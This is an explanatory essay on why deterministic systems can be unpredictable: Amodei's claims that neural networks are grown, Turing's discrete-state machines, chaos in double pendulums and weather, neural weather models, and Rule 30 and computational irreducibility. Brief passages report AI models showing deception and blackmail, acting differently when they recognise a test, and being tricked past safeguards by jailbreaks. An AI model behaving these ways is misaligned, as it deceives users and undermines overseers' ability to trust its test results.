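# Unpredictability in pendulums, programs, databases and neural networks

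## What is the dispute, and what do prediction and control mean?

A deterministic system is one whose present state and inputs fix its next state. Pendulums and planets are deterministic in Newton's physics, and most everyday computer programs are deterministic too. Physicists, mathematicians and programmers have found many cases where nobody can say what such a system will do, even when they know its rules, for several unrelated reasons. The subject gained a new audience with the spread of neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and most other current artificial intelligence. People who build neural networks often say that they are unpredictable, hard to control and poorly understood, and say that ordinary machines and software are not.

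*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. Amodei writes that outsiders are right to worry when they learn that AI's makers do not understand how it works, and he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". When a video game character speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, the software does these things because "a human specifically programmed them in". Generative AI systems, in a phrase he credits to the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". When one summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can explain "at a specific or precise level" why it chose one word over another, or why it makes a mistake on a task it usually gets right.

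A neural network is a very large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the results to get w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. It then puts the total through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative totals with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model, the kind of network that writes text, has billions of weights. Nobody chooses them one by one. The network is grown by a definite numerical procedure, which starts with random weights. Training software gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far off the network's guess was. It then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to shrink the error, and moves every weight a tiny step that way. Over an enormous number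 of examples, the guesses become good. Developers usually add further rounds of training that reward the kinds of answer they want. To produce a reply, the finished network scores every possible next word. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a random draw that favours high scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers do choose the basic architecture (roughly, how the units connect), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as Amodei notes in the essay's first footnote. Amodei also concedes there that people understand and sometimes control many systems "at the level of principles but not in detail", such as economies, snowflakes, human evolution and cellular automata. People who repeat the claim tend to leave this concession out. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes colour by a fixed rule about its neighbours, and the rule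 may fit on one line. It is an artificial system about as completely defined as anything people have made, yet they still can't understand or control its behaviour in detail. This considerably weakens the case for "unprecedented". The claim has to rest on something narrower, perhaps that no earlier technology of comparable importance had working parts its makers could not explain. Even that may have precedents older than software. In *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, Ruby (2026) accepts the division between built and grown technologies but points out that people have relied on the grown kind since they first bred crops and animals.

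Public debate about AI seldom distinguishes between prediction, control and understanding. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* of "ample evidence" that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control", citing observed behaviours such as obsessions, deception and blackmail. The same essay describes scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. These statements can both be true because the first concerns particular behaviours and the second concerns measured skill. The journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that AI's makers cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it.

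That "because" needs an argument, since understanding, prediction and control don't always occur together. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, and historians know of no physical theory they used. A modern astronomer understands eclipses and predicts them to the second but cannot change them. A rider controls a horse without knowing how its brain works. A double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, obeys equations that a physics student can write down, but chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences, soon ruins any forecast of its motion.

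### Turing on both sides

The mathematician Alan Turing set out both sides of the dispute in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper is famous for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. To say which machines may play, Turing had to describe how computers differ from the rest of the physical world.

In that description, computers are discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. Turing's example is a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. Two small tables describe it completely. One gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, and the other shows whether the lamp is lit in each position. Anyone who has the tables, the starting position and the lever settings over time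 can work out everything the wheel will do. The French mathematician Laplace similarly imagined an intelligence that could compute the whole future from the present positions and forces of all particles. Turing thought that predicting a discrete-state machine was much closer to being practical. In the physical universe, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Turing wrote that "this phenomenon does not occur" in discrete-state machines. Real computers are close enough to this ideal that reasonably accurate knowledge of their state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later.

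The argument is sound, but it applies only to differences too small to change which state the machine is in. The wheel's positions are far apart, so a small error in measuring its angle cannot become an error about which position it is in. But changing one digit in a computer's store does change the state, and the program may do something else entirely from then on. An observer can know a discrete state exactly and still find its consequences hard to work out. The state can also contain a lot of information. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer, then one of the few in existence, at about 2 to the power of 165,000.

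Later in the paper, Turing answers an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A variant of the objection is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," mostly because he had calculated too little, or too hastily, before deciding what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This applies to Amodei's account of ordinary software. The tipping button is in the app because someone put it there, but even a programmer who wrote every line doesn't automatically know all the consequences, and the app may do some things because nobody worked out what the lines would do together.

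The paper also describes a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that Turing had set up on the Manchester machine. When a user supplied a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number. His point was that watching a system, even for a very long time, may never reveal the law it follows. Turing could predict every output by running the program, so the difficulty arises only for an observer who lacks it. *Randomness and Determination, from Physics and Computing* accordingly attributes to Turing the view that programs are unpredictable in practice but not in principle. That interpretation fits the number program and the surprises, but it fits less well with Turing's earlier theorem, also mentioned in the 1950 paper, that there are questions about machines which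 a given machine must answer wrongly or never answer at all.

The passage most relevant to this dispute is in the seventh section, on learning machines. Turing thought it would be too laborious to write a program that imitates an adult mind, so he proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through reward and punishment signals that make the preceding behavior more or less likely to recur. He wrote that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil does. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers aim to have a clear mental picture of the machine at every moment and achieve it only "with a struggle".

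So Turing foresaw the condition that alarmed Amodei, and treated it as a normal result of teaching a machine instead of programming it. But this doesn't make it a precedent, because no taught machine did anything of consequence in 1950. Turing had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The passage matters more because it separates understanding from prediction, since the teacher can partly predict the pupil without understanding it.

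### State, determinism, specification, control

Engineers define the state of a system at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, is enough to predict its later outputs uniquely (Frazzoli, 2011, *Lecture 7*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology), so nothing else about the past is needed. For a simple pendulum, the state is an angle and a speed. For a running program, it is the contents of memory and the place the machine has reached in the code. For a language model halfway through a reply, it is the weights and the text so far, plus whatever the software needs to make its next random draw. Prediction also requires the inputs. Even if a bank's computer follows its rules perfectly, nobody can predict tomorrow's balances, because nobody knows what the customers will do.

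The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if, given how things are at one time, "the way things go thereafter is fixed as a matter of natural law". Laplace conflated determinism with predictability, and the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism as predictability as late as 1982. But the encyclopedia says that for finite agents inside the world, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". Predicting a deterministic system can require more measurement or computing than any such agent can manage. Chance processes can also be quite predictable. In standard quantum physics, nothing fixes when a given radioactive atom will decay, yet half the atoms in any sizeable lump reliably decay within the half-life.

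This matters for language models because of that random draw. Chance explains only a small part of their unpredictability, though Amodei seemed to offer it as the explanation when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the models were "very unpredictable" and then called them "inherently statistical systems". An operator can have the software always take the highest-scoring word, or reuse the same random numbers, and the same prompt will then produce the same reply, apart from small effects of rounding and hardware. Doing so wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. An outside observer may not even be able to tell whether a program uses chance. Turing observed that a program that bases its choices on the digits of π behaves much like one that chooses at random.

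A specification is a precise statement of what a system is supposed to do, against which people can check its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app to block nuisance calls. Under the specification, the programmer must make the app keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it, and refuse calls from listed numbers. Because of this specification, it is a fact and not a matter of taste that an app that lets a listed number through is malfunctioning. The philosopher Raymond Turner distinguishes specifications from descriptions by what people correct when there is a mismatch. They change a description to fit the system, but change the system to fit its specification. The software architect Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, thinks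 programmers lose this standard for correcting a system when a language model writes their code. The layers beneath an ordinary program come with contracts, and a breach is a bug that someone can find and fix. No such contract covers the step from a request in English to code, so a disappointing result does not count as a breach.

Control is the ability to bring a system into a chosen set of states and keep it there, usually by measuring and correcting. A thermostat does this for a room without forecasting draughts or who will open the door. Control requires a way to act on the system and at least a rough specification of the wanted states. How much understanding it requires depends on the case, and holding back an AI model, for example, requires no theory of its weights. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control of a model depends on how carefully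 developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Three things one might predict

Another machine in Turing's paper shows that predictability depends on what a forecaster has to predict. A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities, and a digital computer could not predict exactly what it would type for the value of π. The computer could still give the right sort of answer. Turing suggested that it choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. If those figures describe the analyser correctly, a forecaster cannot predict the exact result of the next run, but does know the statistics of many runs and that every result will lie between 3.12 and 3.16. That range is enough for an engineer who needs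 π to within 0.05.

Someone who could predict every outcome exactly would also have the statistics and the bound. Someone who can't may still be able to get either of the other two. Good statistics don't supply a bound, however. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent, but a payment system that handles a million transactions a day would still fail once a day on average. Statistics also hold only while conditions stay like those in which they were collected. This is a particular problem with AI models that can recognise a test and act differently in it. James Henry writes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that no pile of passing tests then proves anything. The tests may still be evidence, even though they are not proof.

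Scaling laws predict statistics, namely average scores over many tasks. Hardly anyone needs to predict a chatbot's exact next word. Nearly all the dangers in Amodei's 2025 essay concern bounds on a model's behaviour. Banks and operators of safety-critical equipment hold back from using models because nobody can fully set those bounds. Developers cannot rule out jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, because they can only discover one by trying it. When people in this debate call a model unpredictable, they usually mean that no one can guarantee it will never do a certain thing.

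### Four obstacles

Sometimes the forecaster lacks information about the system's state. This is the case with the electron and the avalanche, and with Turing's number program for anyone who sees only its replies. A chatbot's customers also lack this information, since they only send and receive text, but the company that holds the weights can read every number in the network at every step. Henry objects to the phrase "black box" because it merges these two situations and makes a limit on access sound like a limit of the technology.

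Even with full information, a prediction may take too much computation. Turing's surprises were a mild case, since he could have done the calculations. For a language model, the amount of computation depends on what is being predicted. Predicting the exact reply to one prompt takes one run of the network. But nobody will ever establish a bound that holds for all prompts by trying each one, because 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10 to the power of 470 different sequences.

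Neither data nor computing power guarantees human understanding. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since the 1980s, but Henry notes that they still argue about what the wiring does and why. The gap between having the data and understanding it can be even wider with a neural network. A second copy with the same weights, prompt and random numbers, on the same hardware, will predict the first copy's reply word for word, but the person running both may have no idea why either produced it.

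The last obstacle is the lack of any statement of what the system should do, and it would remain even if all the others were removed. Turing discussed this problem in an argument about people. A rule can tell drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may light both together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that rules of conduct for every eventuality, "even those arising from traffic lights", appear to be impossible. A request for a good summary or an honest answer is far less specific than a traffic rule, and someone who predicted every word of the reply could still be unable to say whether it was correct.

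## Why can a double pendulum not be forecast for long?

Nobody knows the state of a physical system exactly, but the error often matters little. Clockmakers could rely on the single pendulum because small errors stay small. For narrow swings, its period is close to 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the arm and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the width of the swing hardly matters. Suppose someone tries to release a frictionless pendulum 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) from the vertical and misses by 0.001 radian. After an hour, its timing will be off by less than a twentieth of a second. The error grows in proportion to time, so halving the initial error doubles how long the forecast stays good.

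Hanging a second arm from the end of the first makes a pendulum's large swings hard to predict. In Harvard's *Chaotic Pendulum*, a lecture demonstration, each of the two aluminium arms is about 27 cm long. When the swings are small, the motion is a mixture of two regular ones. The arms swing together with a period of 1.2 seconds and in opposite directions with a period of 0.5 seconds. The same equations hold for large swings, but when a demonstrator starts the pendulum at 90 degrees, the arms whirl, reverse and speed up without warning, and no two releases give the same motion, however carefully the demonstrator repeats them. After about a minute, friction has removed enough energy to make the motion nearly predictable for the remaining eight or nine minutes.

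Single and double pendulums both have positions where a tiny difference can change what happens next, such as when an arm is almost upright and could fall either way. In a single pendulum without friction, the energy fixes the speed at every angle, so the pendulum repeats one cycle. The arms of a double pendulum pass energy back and forth, and the total energy doesn't determine how much each arm has. The motion therefore need not repeat, and it keeps returning to such sensitive positions.

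### The horizon formula

Chaos is bounded deterministic motion in which tiny differences in starting state grow exponentially. A pendulum's angles have only a limited range, so a growing error is soon as large as the motion itself. Two bank deposits that earn compound interest also drift apart exponentially, but they have no such limit and the gap remains the same fraction of the total, so the balances are not hard to forecast.

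If two copies of a chaotic system start a small distance δ₀ apart, their separation after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. A forecast fails when the error reaches the largest value the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

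The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so a large improvement in measurement buys little time.

Shinbrot, Grebogi and colleagues (1992), in *Chaos in a double pendulum*, measured the exponent of a real double pendulum. Such a measurement compares runs that start as nearly alike as possible. If the difference between two runs grows exponentially, a graph of its logarithm against time is a straight line with slope λ. The team found λ = 7.5 ± 1.5 per second, and their simulation of an idealised pendulum gave 7.9 ± 0.4. Toppling alone can explain a rate of this size, since errors grow at about 7.3 per second when a single uniform rod as long as one of Harvard's arms falls from upright.

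With λ = 7.5, an error of 0.001 radian grows to a full radian (57 degrees) in ln(1000)/7.5, or about 0.9 seconds. Measuring the starting angle a million times more precisely adds only ln(1,000,000)/7.5, or about 1.8 seconds, and would require locating the tip of a 27 cm arm to within about the width of an atom. If the exponent stayed the same for the whole chaotic minute, forecasting that minute would require knowing the starting angle to about 195 decimal places, and the angle of a metal bar has no physical meaning at anything like that precision.

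The formula is approximate because its exponent is an average over periods when errors grow faster or slower, and because errors stop growing once they are as large as the motion itself. The exponent also varies with the pendulum's energy, which is why Harvard's pendulum becomes less chaotic as it loses energy.

### Rounding errors in one line of arithmetic

A simulation avoids the measurement problem because the programmer can choose the starting state exactly, but the computer's arithmetic introduces its own errors. The physicist Mike Wheatland simulated two double pendulums that start 0.001 degrees apart, and he warns in *The Double Pendulum* that the standard numerical method he used doesn't stay accurate for long.

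The logistic map, a one-line formula, has the same problem. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1−x), and repeats. If x is written as sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 per step. Computers usually store such numbers to 53 binary digits, with a rounding error of about one part in 10 to the power of 16. After about 50 doublings, that error is as large as the whole range of x. If one program computes 4x(1−x) and another computes the algebraically equal 4x−4x², they round differently and their results soon become unrelated.

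Each program will still repeat its own sequence exactly on every run, as Turing expected of discrete-state machines, but neither sequence is the one that exact arithmetic would give.

A programmer can fix this by carrying roughly one more binary digit per step. A laptop can easily handle the thousand or so extra digits needed for a thousand steps. The map also has an exact formula, x = sin²(2ⁿθ) after n steps, so a forecaster can calculate step n without computing the earlier ones. None of this helps with a real pendulum, because the extra digits would have to come from measurement. Chaos is a problem of missing information, so it remains even with solved equations and plenty of computing power.

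### Why the weather may have a fixed horizon

Laplace imagined an intelligence with exact knowledge of the present. Adilson Motter and David Campbell write in *Chaos at fifty* (Physics Today, 2013) that physicists before the 19th century tacitly assumed that approximate knowledge would give an approximately correct forecast. They credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with ending that belief in 1963. Ruelle objected in *Early chaos theory* (2014) that scientists had known about the exponential growth of errors for more than a century, and pointed to Henri Poincaré's essay on chance, "Le hasard".

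In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz studied a very simplified model of convection with three equations. Its solutions stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating cycle, and slightly different starting states can develop into considerably different ones.

This kind of chaos sets no final limit on how far ahead we can forecast. By the horizon formula, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same time, ln(10)/λ. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have such a limit, because it contains motions of many sizes and errors in the small ones grow faster. An error in the position of a cloud spoils the forecast of a storm, which then spoils the forecast of the weather system around it. Tim Palmer pointed out in Physics Today in 2024 that Lorenz's 1963 equations cannot show this, because they don't describe how motions of different sizes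 interact. The phrase "butterfly effect" comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz discussed the 1969 result, although most people now use it for the simpler sensitivity to small errors found in the 1963 equations.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder works through the arithmetic in Backreaction's *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020). Suppose a network of weather stations allows a five-day forecast. A finer network captures smaller motions, but errors in those grow faster, so it adds only two and a half days. The next refinement adds one and a quarter days. The total, 5 + 2½ + 1¼ + …, never exceeds 10 days, however fine the network becomes. In the horizon formula, λ now rises as the initial error shrinks, instead of staying constant.

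Whether the total is finite depends on how much faster the smaller motions are. Meteorologists describe this by how wind energy falls as the motions get smaller. If k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, the energy E at each k falls roughly as k^(−3) for motions larger than about 400 km, and more slowly, as k^(−5/3), for smaller ones. A rough estimate of the time an eddy takes to turn over, and so to spoil the forecast at the next size up, is 1/√(k³E). With the −3 law this time is the same at every size, so each refinement adds as much as the one before and the total has no limit. With the −5/3 law, halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63, so the total is finite.

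The fixed horizon depends on the smaller motions, and critics have faulted this part of Lorenz's derivation. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, report that the main objection to the 1969 model is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 law at the scale of whole weather systems. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, called it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have such a horizon. They thought the evidence supported one for disturbances that are small compared with the weather but much larger than the scale at which the air's viscosity smooths out motion. An actual butterfly may be too small to fall in that range. In a letter to Physics Today, *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argued that viscosity would damp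 out a wingbeat long before it could cause a tornado, though they do not dispute that prediction has limits.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in practice, errors in the large features of the starting state may often ruin a forecast before any error has time to spread up from the smallest scales.

### Neural weather models and the two-week limit

Conventional forecasting programs solve approximate equations for air, heat and moisture. Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten them on many standard scores with a tiny fraction of the computation. Most of these networks were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state 6 or 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back into the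 network.

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested whether one such network, Pangu-Weather, has a fixed horizon. It compared groups of forecasts whose starting states differed slightly with similar groups from ICON, a German physics-based model. When the differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's measurements, the two models broadly agreed. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, the spread among ICON's forecasts grew explosively in the first hours. In Pangu-Weather, the energy of the spread grew only about threefold in three days and ended up five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Taken at face value, the network's results would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

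In June 2026, Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* extended the test to six AI models, including a hybrid that combines a network with physical equations. It also varied the initial uncertainty over three orders of magnitude and ran the forecasts for 45 days. A forecast counted as failed when its spread reached a quarter of its maximum. By that measure, ICON's horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger network from Microsoft, followed the simple horizon formula down to the smallest uncertainty tested, and each cut in the error added the same amount of time. Some other models did show fast early growth and a limit, but the growth came from rounding and other numerical noise on the graphics chips, much as in the logistic map, whereas in ICON it starts in regions of rain and storms. In two of these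 models the growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors.

These networks are therefore easier to forecast than the atmosphere they imitate, at least for very small errors. Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. Even the best reconstruction of past weather has far larger errors, so the data contain no examples of how very small ones grow.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used a procedure like training on GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, but kept the weights fixed and adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that actually occurred. They lengthened the forecast in stages. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case.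 In a smaller set of 61 cases, forecasts of a standard pressure-height measure stayed useful for 27.5 days and were statistically better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The longer runs needed 64-bit arithmetic, because ordinary 32-bit rounding made the fine adjustments useless beyond about two weeks.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, since the method uses the weather that it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim offer them as proof that such starting states exist. They argue that if small errors always ruined forecasts of the large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should give a good forecast for a month, so small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. They also note that the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce, which makes a lucky fit less likely. But weather maps six hours apart are very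 similar and don't count as independent tests, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The main objection is that the adjustments may correct GraphCast's own mistakes instead of errors in the measured weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Part of that gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only some of the adjusted information. But their November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens the objection. They left the starting state unchanged and made small corrections to GraphCast's weights for each case. This improved the forecasts about as much, so the improvement alone can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then tried accepting a change to the starting state only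 if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvement narrowed from 64% to 10%, and corrections to the weights provided the rest of the improvement. This method may well yield better estimates of the real atmosphere, but the result also suggests that many of the original adjustments were compensating for the model's errors.

The hindcasts show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a suitable starting state, but not that the atmosphere itself would produce the same weather from that state. GraphCast is poorly suited to settling that question because it handles tiny errors wrongly. Selz and Craig consider the physics-based models more reliable here. Their evidence is also incomplete, because the 12-to-13-day limit comes from a simulation and nobody can run the Earth twice with a tiny change to check it.

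In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation of why the networks forecast so well while lacking the butterfly effect. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail from a toy atmosphere, also invented by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid early growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the coarsely trained network, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value. Such a network apparently learns the average influence of small motions without the rapid error growth they cause.

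Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version showed butterfly-like growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the toy one, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its mistakes more chances to accumulate. Hassanzadeh's team doesn't claim the growth is the real butterfly effect, and stresses that the networks without it are still chaotic in the way Lorenz's 1963 system is.

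Newer networks produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based system. It found that all four spread errors from small scales to large ones over time, but struggle with the fast early growth. The clearest failure was NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid, which began with less than a tenth of the expected spread at a scale of about 400 km and never caught up. The other three started with about as much spread as possible at that scale, so they had little room to show fast growth. The study used only one starting date, 26 June 2021, the same stormy day that Selz and Craig chose.

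The missing butterfly effect hardly matters yet for everyday forecasting. Selz and Craig estimate that the effect would begin to dominate only if uncertainty in the starting state fell to 10 or 20% of its present level. Unusual weather, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent, may be an exception.

### What stays predictable

Chaos prevents long forecasts of an exact state, but it can leave long-run averages predictable. In the logistic map, repeated doubling spreads the angle θ evenly for nearly every starting value. Since sin²θ is below one quarter for exactly a third of all angles, x will spend a third of its time below one quarter in the long run. We can predict this without knowing the starting value to 53 digits. Some special starting values are exceptions (x = ¾ stays at ¾ forever), but the slightest error moves the sequence away from them.

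Weather forecasters rely on averages too. ECMWF reported in 2015 that it could predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead. The ocean changes slowly, and averaging over a month removes much of the day-to-day weather that nobody can forecast that far ahead.

Without friction, a double pendulum still conserves its total energy, and with friction that energy only falls. If the pendulum starts from rest, its centre of mass can therefore never rise above its starting height, however wildly the arms move. Friction also makes the very distant future easier to forecast than the next five seconds because, as UNLV's *A long-exposure photograph illustrating the double pendulum and chaos* points out, every run ends with both arms hanging straight down.

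Finally, the motion stays inside a known region. Demonstrators can't know where the arms will be a few seconds from now, but two 27 cm arms reach only a little over half a metre from the pivot, so anyone standing further away is safe. Harvard tells demonstrators never to stop the arms by hand, and to use a piece of scrap wood from a safe distance instead.

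## Can some systems be predicted only by running them?

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail when the starting state isn't measured precisely enough. This problem disappears when the state is a short row of ones and zeros, which anyone can copy without error. But if a process takes a trillion steps, a forecaster still wants a way to find the result without doing them all. The logistic map is chaotic but has such a shortcut, the formula sin²(2ⁿθ), while some other processes may have none.

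In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram began a systematic study of elementary cellular automata, the simplest processes that might be predictable only by running them. Each is an endless row of cells that hold 0 (white) or 1 (black). At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

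Rule 30 (00011110 in binary) amounts to a short formula:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If row 0 contains a single 1, row 1 is 111. In row 2, the leftmost new cell has 0, 0, 1 above it and becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1. The next has 0, 1, 1 above it and also becomes 1. The middle cell has 1, 1, 1 above it and becomes 1 XOR 1 = 0. Its right-hand neighbour has 1, 1, 0 above it and becomes 0, and the last cell has 1, 0, 0 above it and becomes 1. Two more rounds complete the first five rows:

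```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The center column of Rule 30's pattern begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks like a series of coin tosses. According to *Rule 30*, an October 2026 project page by Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the column passes standard tests of randomness, and Wolfram's team has computed a billion of its cells without finding a pattern. Wolfram's Mathematica software used Rule 30 for many years to generate random integers.

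### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Rule 90 is slightly simpler, since each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbors. From a single 1, row 3 is 1010101, and row 4 has a 1 at each end with seven 0s between them. XOR adds two bits and keeps only whether the sum is odd or even, so these rows are Pascal's triangle with odd numbers replaced by 1, even numbers by 0, and an extra 0 between neighboring entries. The cell at step t, k cells to the right of the start, is therefore the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+k)/2) mod 2, or 0 if t + k is odd.

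A theorem of the 19th-century mathematician Édouard Lucas makes this quick to evaluate. C(n, m) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of m lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. For the cell 40 places to the right at step 1,000, n is 1,000, or 1111101000 in binary, and m is 520, or 1000001000. Both 1s of m line up with 1s of n, so the cell is black. Finding this by running the rule would take about a million cell updates.

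The shortcut works because some contributions cancel. After two steps of Rule 90, a single 1 becomes two 1s, at offsets −2 and 2, because its two contributions to the middle cell cancel. Two steps therefore act like one step with neighbours twice as far away, four steps like one with neighbours four times as far away, and so on for each power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps can replace 1,000 steps for any starting row. If that row is random, Rule 90's pattern looks random too, yet each cell at step 1,000 is the XOR of only 64 starting cells. A random appearance is therefore poor evidence that no shortcut exists.

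In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) write Rule 30 as left + centre + right + (centre × right), where the new cell is black if the total is odd. Without the product, this would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's. Because of the product, a forecaster cannot trace each starting cell's influence separately and combine the results at the end. But a rule with a product can still have a shortcut. Rule 22 adds the product of all three cells to Rule 150, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a closed form for it. From a single black cell, every second row of Rule 22 is a row of Rule 90 stretched to twice its width.

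### Defining irreducibility

Wolfram proposed in a 1985 paper, and at length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, that shortcuts like these are exceptions. He calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He derives this proposal from a broader conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out every computation a computer can. If so, a forecaster's computer is no more sophisticated than the system and has no general way to predict its behaviour faster than the system produces it. Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) that Wolfram neither defines "as many steps" precisely nor gives a formal proof.

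Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to define irreducibility in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Requiring every method to pass through exactly the same states is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one. It would avoid the true intermediate rows without saving any work. It is also not enough to require that the rows keep growing more complex in their information content. A rule that adds one black cell at each end would pass, although row n can be written down directly as 2n + 1 black cells.

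Their definition compares a straightforward simulation, which writes out all the rows in order, with any program that can compute row n for every n. The program approximates the simulation if, on its way to row n, it writes down data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁, and one fixed procedure can turn each rᵢ into row i in much less time than the simulation spends on an average row. The automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row n for every n approximates the simulation. Rule 90 is not irreducible, because a program can reach row 1,000 in six jumps without producing such data for most of the 999 rows before it.

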